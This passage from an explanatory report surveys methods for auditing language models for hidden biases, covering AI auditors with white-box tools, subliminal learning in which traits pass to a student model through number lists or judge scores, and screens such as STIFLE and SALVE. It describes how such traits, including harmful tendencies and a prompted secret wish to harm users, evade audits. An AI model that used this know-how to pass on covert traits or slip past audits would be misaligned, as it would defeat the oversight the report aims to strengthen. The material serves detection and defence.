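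The researchers told the auditor, Gemma 4 31B, that the model answered medical questions and might or might not be biased. They gave the auditor ten of the model's answers to start with: three about patients from the affected group, two in which they had changed the patient's group, and five ordinary ones. They balanced accuracy across these sets because the auditor could otherwise have found the bias from the wrong answers alone. The auditor could then write up to 15 more prompts or use white-box tools, and a third model scored its conclusion from 1 to 5.

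The auditor did best on race and worst on age. This matched how often the models' written reasoning openly used the patient's group when they chose the biased answer:

| Planted bias | Biased answers whose reasoning used the attribute |
|---|---|
| Low doses for Asian patients | 79% |
| Rheumatoid arthritis for women | 44% |
| Aggressive treatment for young patients | 9% |

Across the 163 models, the auditor tended to score higher without white-box tools when a model's reasoning mentioned the bias more often (a correlation of 0.79). Written reasoning can thus be very useful for detecting one bias and nearly useless for detecting another in the same kind of model. In hiring, by contrast, Claude mentioned race in none of its 63 changed decisions. One possible reason is that race is an accepted, though often dubious, part of medical explanations, while the hiring prompts forbade its use. This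 cannot be the whole explanation, because age is at least as respectable a medical reason and the models seldom mentioned it.

White-box tools helped the auditor most with the biases it found easiest to detect without them. All three tools improved its scores on race, but steering towards honesty lowered its scores on age by an average of 0.21 points. In one audit of a race-biased model, a tool that translates activations into related words produced "Asians" and "ethnicity" alongside "dosage" and "minimal", and the auditor correctly concluded that the model gave Asian patients low doses. In an audit of an age-biased model, a steered answer mentioned lithium, which the patient had never taken. The auditor spent one run pursuing a theory about lithium and bipolar disorder, and never tested age in any run.

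The auditor also stopped early when it had no white-box tools, using an average of only 3.4 of its 15 turns even though its instructions encouraged it to use most of them. Some of its failures may therefore be due more to stopping early than to a lack of evidence.

### Whether explanations help people

The investigators in these audits were language models. Experiments with people have mostly used simpler explanations of image classifiers, and the results are discouraging. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some of the classifiers relied on a shortcut, such as a tag that the researchers had added to the pictures of one breed. The researchers warned participants about possible shortcuts in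 half of the experimental conditions.

Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation, or only the predictions. The first highlighted the pixels that most influenced a prediction. The second measured how much the model relied on a concept that somebody had specified, such as stripes. The third showed the most influential training images. These are the median ratings, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely):

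| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Highlighted pixels | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who had no warning, explanations lowered the typical rating of the shortcut model from 4 to 3, which indicates doubt but not rejection. Only people who had both a warning and the concept method rejected the model. That method requires someone to name the concept beforehand, so it can only test an existing suspicion.

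Adebayo and colleagues also tested the explanations directly, on models trained on images of dogs and medical X-rays. The pixel maps often highlighted a hospital's tag even when the model ignored it, which would cause false alarms. They were also poor at revealing reliance on a blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) counters that some explanations may expose unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to score them. But the score rates the explanation, and people may still miss what it shows.

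*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that uninformative explanations can make people worse at predicting a model's decisions than having no explanation. In its experiments, which included a biased classifier of wolves and huskies, people tried to learn how a model would classify new images.

Accurate explanations can mislead people too. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) showed 83 people a model that predicted who would pass the bar exam. It predicted that every Black man would fail and that everyone else would pass. Because most candidates pass, it was right 93.7% of the time, slightly less often than a rule that predicts everyone will pass. Participants reviewed eight candidates. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had built the model. A second group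 also saw the model's accuracy, and a third saw all of this plus profiles of similar candidates and charts of the candidate's scores. All the information was true, but none of it explained the model's rule.

People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others, and trusted it more than the group with the least information did. In that least-informed group, 12 of 28 people noticed a problem with race or gender, a higher share than in the other two groups. Nobody worked out the full rule, although it can be stated in one sentence. As in the Penn State experiments with faces, most people did not sort the cases by race, and the extra charts gave them many other things to look at.

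### Are planted biases a fair test?

A planted behaviour comes from a few thousand to tens of thousands of examples that all concern one thing, while a stereotype from pretraining comes from patterns spread over billions of documents. Planted behaviours may therefore leave clearer traces in the activations, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. Tools that find planted behaviours could fail on natural biases.

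*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) tested whether the way a quirk is planted in a model affects how easily it can be found. The researchers trained 61 small models to show one of three harmless quirks, such as favouring Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. White-box tools still found the quirk far more easily in some models than in others. When the researchers mixed the quirk into one stage of a model's original training, which is closer to how a natural bias arises, it was usually among the hardest to find. Quirks were also hard to find in most models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers. Activation oracles identified the quirk an average of 16.3% of the time in these models, against 41.1% in models trained on it directly.

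This supports the objection, but Wang and colleagues found that planting a behaviour can also make it harder to detect. Narrow training may damage a model's general abilities, which makes some tools less effective. When they re-examined 19 of the quirky models, a tool that converts activations into words found the quirks more easily in models that had kept more of their general knowledge. Among their own medical models, those with better medical accuracy showed clearer signs of the race bias, but those with better conversational skills showed weaker signs of the gender bias. A success rate on planted biases could therefore overestimate or underestimate the rate on natural ones, and nobody yet knows which.

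Testing tools on natural behaviour avoids the problem. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had a language model search ordinary conversations for odd behaviour and then edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a function for generating random numbers in 26 of 30 answers. Renaming the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 in 30, so the names had caused the error. The researchers also gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better with any of three tools for reading activations, including sparse autoencoders, than with the conversation alone.

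The tools usually described both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. One tool, which describes activations in plain language, reported that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

This is the best evidence so far that success on planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones, but it covers only methods that read activations. The researchers excluded steering, which changes activations, because it could have come close to running the experiment itself. The more convincing results on natural bias, from Karvonen and Marks and from Ahsan and Wallace, came from changing activations tied to an attribute those researchers had chosen. In this test, an edit also had to change a behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points to count as mattering. Hiring biases are often only a few points, so whether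 a tool can help find them remains largely untested.

A full investigation by Karvonen and colleagues costs about $1 to $2, so an auditor who sees a suspicious feature or a strange line of reasoning can check it cheaply by editing the input. Confirming a bias of a few points would still take hundreds of input pairs.

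## Screening data that carries a bias without showing it

Viewers who missed the link between race and emotion in a set of photographs could have found it by counting, but some training data carries a bias without containing anything a reader could recognise or count. In subliminal learning, for example, one model can pick up another's preferences by training on plain lists of numbers. Auditors can still screen such data by measuring the probability a model assigns to it or how training on it changes a model. The simplest screens work only if the auditor already suspects a particular bias.

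### Owls in lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, first reported the effect, and *Nature* published their full paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in April 2026. Their main experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers instruct a language model to love owls. This version of the model is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues many short sequences of numbers, producing lists such as "285, 574, 384".
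3. A filter discards every answer that is not a plain list of numbers in a strict format.
4. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists and ask about its favourite animal.

The student's training data contains neither the instruction nor the word "owl". Yet Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite. Code and written-out solutions to maths problems also transmitted traits. A teacher that gave harmful answers passed this tendency on through numbers, even after the researchers removed those with bad associations, such as 666. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that preferences for animals and faces can also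 pass between models that handle images, though the strength of the effect varied with the preference and the model.

Cloud and colleagues checked whether their filter had missed some references to the trait. They read many examples, asked language models to classify the data, and put examples in a model's prompt to see whether the model would acquire the trait. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait.

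Examining a model's internals did not help much either. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) compared a model's activations on 512 of a teacher's lists with its activations on 512 ordinary lists, and found no trace of the animal. The gradients, which influence methods also use, partly revealed the trait when the researchers had created the teacher by altering its activations, but not when they had created it with a prompt. They concede that they probably would not have recognised the signal without already knowing the trait.

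The lists must still differ from ordinary ones in some way. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) examined how often each number came first in a teacher's answers. In small models saved at different points in pretraining, the first numbers became concentrated on fewer values as transfer improved. A person who counted the first numbers could notice this pattern, but would have no reason to connect it with a fondness for dogs.

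### Why the student moves towards the teacher

The effect is strongest when teacher and student come from the same base model. In Cloud and colleagues' tests, lists written by a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not one based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could influence each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same saved model.

A toy example shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose a model has only two parameters, *a* and *b*, which both start at 0. Its preference for owls equals *b*, and its answer on a number task equals *a* + *b*, so the two tasks share a parameter, as tasks in real models do.

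1. Making the teacher love owls raises its *b* to 1, which also changes its answer on the number task from 0 to 1.
2. The student starts with both parameters at 0 and learns to copy the teacher's answer. Both parameters affect the answer equally, so training raises them equally.
3. The student's answer reaches 1 when *a* and *b* are both 0.5. Its liking for owls has risen from 0 to 0.5, although the training data contained only numbers.

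A model from another family would use its parameters differently. If its answer on the number task were *a* − *b*, copying the teacher would raise *a* to 0.5 and lower *b* to −0.5, which would reduce this student's preference for owls.

Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, gives a more general version. Let Δ be the change in parameters that turned the original model into the teacher, and let *J* be a table of how much each output responds to each parameter. For small changes, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about *J*Δ, and the student's first training step points in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between this step and Δ is

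Δᵀ*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = ‖*J*Δ‖²

which is a sum of squares and so cannot be negative. Whatever the task, the first small step therefore moves the student towards the teacher or leaves it no further away. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem to this effect. It covers only one small step from a shared starting point, and it does not give the size of the effect.

The size of the effect depends heavily on how developers train the student. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned students on 25,800 lists from a teacher model biased towards cats. When training could change every parameter, the student named cats as its favourite animal 3% of the time. When training could change only a very small add-on to the model, called a rank-1 adapter, it did so 87% of the time. This is surprising because developers often restrict training to limit unintended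 changes. Adding new lists also strengthened the effect, but repeating a small set did not have the same result.

Feng and colleagues suspect that restricted training favours simple solutions, and that adopting the teacher's preference is a simple way to fit the lists. They also found that many students mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday answers but answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, so an auditor who asked only that question would have missed the preference.

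### Testing a suspected statement

Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, showed that social stereotypes can also pass from one model to another through text that looks harmless. They propose a way to screen a dataset before anyone trains on it. The auditor writes down a suspected stereotype as a statement *s* and measures how much each answer *r* to a prompt *p* becomes more probable when the model has read the statement first:

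*w* = log *P*(*r* | *p*, *s*) − log *P*(*r* | *p*)

If the stereotype influenced the data, the average of *w* over the dataset should be unusually high. But almost any added sentence changes the probabilities somewhat, so the auditor repeats the measurement with 20 neutral statements of the same grammatical form. For a stereotype about Muslims, one of these controls was "Volcanoes are inherently powerful and unpredictable". The auditor then calculates

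*z* = (average *w* for the suspected statement − mean of the control averages) / standard deviation of the control averages

and flags the dataset if *z* is above 3. Suppose the control averages have a mean of 0.020 and a standard deviation of 0.008. A suspected statement with an average of 0.050 would have a *z* of 3.75, so the auditor would flag the dataset.

Cho and colleagues tried this on 24 biased datasets and 12 neutral ones, using three models:

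| Bias | Biased datasets flagged | Neutral datasets flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 6 of 6 | 0 of 3 |
| Race | 5 of 6 | 0 of 3 |
| Socioeconomic status | 3 of 6 | 0 of 3 |
| Gender | 1 of 6 | 0 of 3 |
| Total | 15 of 24 | 0 of 12 |

A flag is good evidence of contamination, though with only 12 neutral datasets the true false alarm rate could be as high as 22%. A clean result is much less informative, especially for gender. Cho and colleagues attribute this to the screen being better at detecting biases that transfer strongly. That can't be the whole reason, because in their measurements the gender bias transferred more strongly on average than the biases about race and socioeconomic status.

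The test requires the auditor to suspect a specific bias in advance, because each score is calculated for a particular statement. A dataset shaped by a belief about women may show a large shift under a statement about women and none under a statement about religion. An auditor could test many statements, but would then need a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms. The auditor also needs the model that wrote the data, because models from other families gave inflated scores even on neutral data.

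*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) describes a related test that compares two explanations of the same data. The auditor gives a base model a description of an assistant that loves owls, followed by a list of numbers, and records the probability the model assigns to the list. The auditor repeats this with an assistant that loves trains and adds up the differences over many lists.

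Amram measured success by the chance that data from the owl-loving model scores higher than data from the train-loving one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The result was 0.62 with one list and 0.96 with 30. When Amram instead asked models which assistant had written the lists, GPT-4.1 reached 0.68 and the model that had written them reached 0.61. A model's probabilities can thus contain information missing from its answers.

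The test did less well, scoring 0.70, at telling whether the lists came from an owl-loving model or one with no special instruction, which is closer to what an auditor would need to know. It did better on ordinary advice from a model that Amram had told to harbour a secret wish to harm the user. With 30 answers, it scored 0.94 at telling this model from an uninstructed one, while the two prompted models did no better than chance at the same task. The test also worked partly across model families, which makes it more flexible than Cho and colleagues' screen, but the auditor still has to write the descriptions.

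### Finding a trait without naming it

An auditor with no particular bias in mind can look for whatever a teacher model's datasets have in common. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) call their version of this method STIFLE in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*. The teacher generates several datasets for different tasks, and the auditor fine-tunes a separate copy of the same base model on each. The auditor then subtracts the base model's parameters from each copy's to get a list of changes. A hidden trait should contribute about equally to every list, while a skill's contribution should vary with the task.

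In this invented example, the first two columns of numbers show how far each dataset moves a model in two directions:

| Dataset | Trait | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 1.1 | 2 |
| Code | 0.9 | 6 |
| Maths | 0.9 | 4 |
| Summaries | 1.1 | 8 |
| Mean | 1.0 | 5 |
| Variance | 0.01 | 5 |
| Mean divided by variance | 100 | 1 |

The average change points mostly towards the skill. Dividing the mean change in each direction by its variance makes the result point mostly towards the trait, because the trait hardly varies between datasets. STIFLE does the same calculation without requiring the two directions to be identified first. It computes *S*⁻¹Δ̄, where Δ̄ is the average change and *S* is the covariance matrix of the changes across datasets.

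Egan and colleagues prove that this recovers the trait if three assumptions hold. Every dataset must transmit the trait in the same direction, and more evenly than any skill. The strength of the trait must not rise or fall with the skills. Task-specific changes must roughly cancel out when averaged.

They tested STIFLE on animal preferences with ten tasks, including number lists, code and news summaries. For each task, they estimated the trait from the other nine and removed it from the model trained on that task. The preference disappeared, and performance on the tasks they measured stayed about the same. When they pushed the model several times further in the same direction, it performed worse but began mentioning the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as ones about the capital of France. An auditor could therefore identify the trait by reading the answers, without guessing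 it first.

The method always returns a direction, even when there is no hidden trait, and that direction could represent something harmless, such as a formatting habit. The experiments used only one model, with 7 billion parameters, and every teacher had the same kind of instruction for all ten tasks. A social stereotype may be less uniform and affect stories about people more than solutions to equations, which would break the first assumption. Egan and colleagues reply that a trait with uneven transfer is less dangerous because students don't reliably inherit it. But a social bias confined to text about work could still do harm in a hiring tool.

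Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, try to recover the teacher's instruction in words. Their method, SALVE, searches for the prompt that would make the original model most likely to write the dataset. For a prompt *s*, the average loss on the teacher's answers is

*L*(*s*) = *H* + *D*(*s*)

where *H* is the unpredictability of the teacher's answers and *D*(*s*) is how far the model's answers under *s* differ from the teacher's. *D*(*s*) is never negative and is zero for the teacher's real prompt, so in theory no other prompt fits better. There are far too many possible prompts to try them all, and SALVE approximates the search in three steps:

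1. It replaces the prompt with 128 adjustable lists of numbers and trains these to fit the dataset, while the model itself stays unchanged.
2. It asks the model to repeat its prompt, which turns the trained numbers into words.
3. It builds the prompt one sentence at a time, keeping the candidates that best fit the data.

Hu and colleagues ran SALVE on number lists for four animals, five times per animal, and 18 of the 20 recovered prompts named the correct animal. One prompt from the cat data described an assistant "with a profound love for cats". Seven other prompt-search methods, which did not have the model describe what it had learned, never produced a prompt that named the animal.

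SALVE also recovered traits from datasets that had barely changed their students. Two Llama models, for example, acquired almost no preference under the usual training, but did acquire one when the researchers changed the training method. Testing a student is therefore not enough to show that its dataset is free of bias, because another student might learn the bias from the same data.

Hu and colleagues tested SALVE for false alarms on real comparisons between pairs of answers, using some subsets selected to encourage flattery or harmful behaviour and others chosen at random. A language model that read the recovered prompts could often identify the trait in the selected data, but almost never reported one in the random data. The prompts can also contain invented material. For example, one recovered from the flattery data included the line "I'm very judgmental about carbs" after a promise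 to give only compliments.

A prompt of a few sentences may capture only the strongest effects of a dataset. SALVE could therefore miss a slight gender bias in data that also teaches a model to write code or adopt a cheerful tone. Hu and colleagues studied only datasets that someone had built or selected to have a hidden effect, so SALVE's performance on accidental biases is unknown.

### Bias in the marking

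A biased model can influence a student model without writing any of its training text. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral student write five lists of numbers for each prompt. A judge told to love a certain animal picked the best and worst lists, and the student trained on those choices. The student's preference for the animal rose, but it fell when the researchers swapped the best and worst lists. Each comparison transmitted only one bit of information. The effects were clearer for cats and lions than for pandas.

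Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested a more common form of training, in which a student writes several answers and learns from a judge's scores. They tried 48 combinations of model, task and animals, and excluded two that failed a validity check. In 17 of the other 46, the student moved measurably towards the judge's favourite animal. The effects were small, which Kim and Choi illustrate with a change of about 7% in the relative probability of two animals' names. They did not detect transfer from judges in another model family.

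The researchers could also see what the judges were responding to. In the number tasks, each animal gave the judge a slight preference for larger or smaller numbers, unrelated to the animal's real size. In tasks with invented words, judges favoured letters from the animal's name.

An auditor who examined only the text would see the student's own writing. To find the influence, the auditor would need the scores and the judge that gave them, so developers would have to keep both.

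### Where the signal sits

Madl argues that no single screen will work for every hidden trait, because traits reach the student by different routes. In a small image classifier where the student and teacher started with the same parameters, the signal travelled through the internal layers. Madl compared the direction of the student's first training step with the direction the teacher's parameters had moved as it learned its task. The student learned more when the two directions matched more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.95. In that setting, an auditor can predict the transfer before training the student.

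The same check fails to detect a language model's preference for a single word. Madl trained a teacher to favour the word "seven" and hid that word from the student's training targets. The student's probability of producing "seven" still rose from less than 0.0001 to about 0.5. The teacher had also made words such as "six" and "eight" more probable. A model's final layer handles these words much like "seven", so learning their higher probabilities made the student more likely to produce "seven" too. Hiding the 100 words most similar to "seven" reduced the probability to 0.03.

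Separately trained models learn similar relationships between words, so this preference also passed to a student with a different base model, which does not usually happen. An auditor who relied on the first training step would have seen a poor match and wrongly concluded that the data was safe. But a scan for words that had become unusually probable in the finished student detected the preference almost every time.

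Behaviour that depends on the situation was the hardest to detect. Madl trained a teacher model to agree with users' false claims, then excluded words of agreement and correction from the student model's training targets. The student still acquired about 63% of the teacher's tendency. No single word revealed it, and none of the four audits that Madl tried on two model families detected it.

Transfer is easier in these last two experiments than with unrelated number lists, because words related to "seven" remained in the first and the second used prompts that contained factual claims. When Madl tested a preference for a digit with number lists, the effect was much smaller.

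Most social biases resemble the false-claims case more than the favourite word. A hiring model biased towards men may score a résumé lower when it has a woman's name, without writing "man" more often. A scan for unusual words would miss this bias. A matched-input test could reveal it if the auditor thought to vary the name, because the bias is hidden in the data but shows in the student's decisions.

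### How far this applies to web data

None of these experiments tested ordinary web text, and the main mechanism probably doesn't apply to most of it. That mechanism involves a teacher model whose parameters differ only slightly from the student's, but people wrote much of the text on the web. Even text from another model usually comes from a teacher with different initial parameters, because a model starts pretraining with random ones. Familiar stereotypes in web text are more likely to reach a model through visible patterns, such as which pronouns appear with which jobs.

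Fine-tuning data is a greater concern. A developer who fine-tunes a base model, has it write examples, and trains another copy of the same base model on those examples has essentially recreated the owl experiment.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that faithful paraphrases in ordinary language can transmit a teacher model's preference to a student trained on them. A dolphin-loving teacher increased its student's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points when the text had nothing to do with dolphins, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted the preference. Checking that a paraphrase keeps the original meaning is therefore not enough to rule out bias. The teacher and student were the same model, so the risk is probably lower when developers have another company's model rephrase web pages.

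There is some evidence of transfer between unrelated models. Feng and colleagues discuss earlier work in which a teacher model answered ordinary instructions and a filter removed every answer that seemed to refer to the teacher's preference. The remaining answers could still influence student models from other families. Later investigators found subtle traces of the preference in this data, and people and language models could often identify the preference by reading the answers. Transfer between families may therefore be easier to detect by reading the data than transfer within a family, although Madl's single-word experiments are a reason for caution.

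Human-written text could also carry a signal if a model selected it. Llama 3's quality scores, for example, shaped the educational part of FineWeb. The experiments with judges make this plausible, but they used number lists and invented words, and none of these studies measured the effect in web pages. Kim and Choi did not detect transfer between model families, which suggests that a judge unrelated to the student is less risky.

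The effect of mixing a little model-written text into a huge corpus is also hard to predict. Hu and colleagues could recover traits from mixtures of a teacher's lists and unrelated data, so dilution does not always erase the signal. Feng and colleagues found that training all of a model's parameters requires far more data to produce the effect than training a small adapter. Pretraining changes all the parameters, but it also uses trillions of tokens.

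The most practical way to check data that a model wrote or scored is to test that model directly. For example, an auditor can give the model pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's gender and measure a bias that would be invisible in lists of numbers the model generated. The auditor needs a record of exactly which model was used, which dataset makers often leave out.
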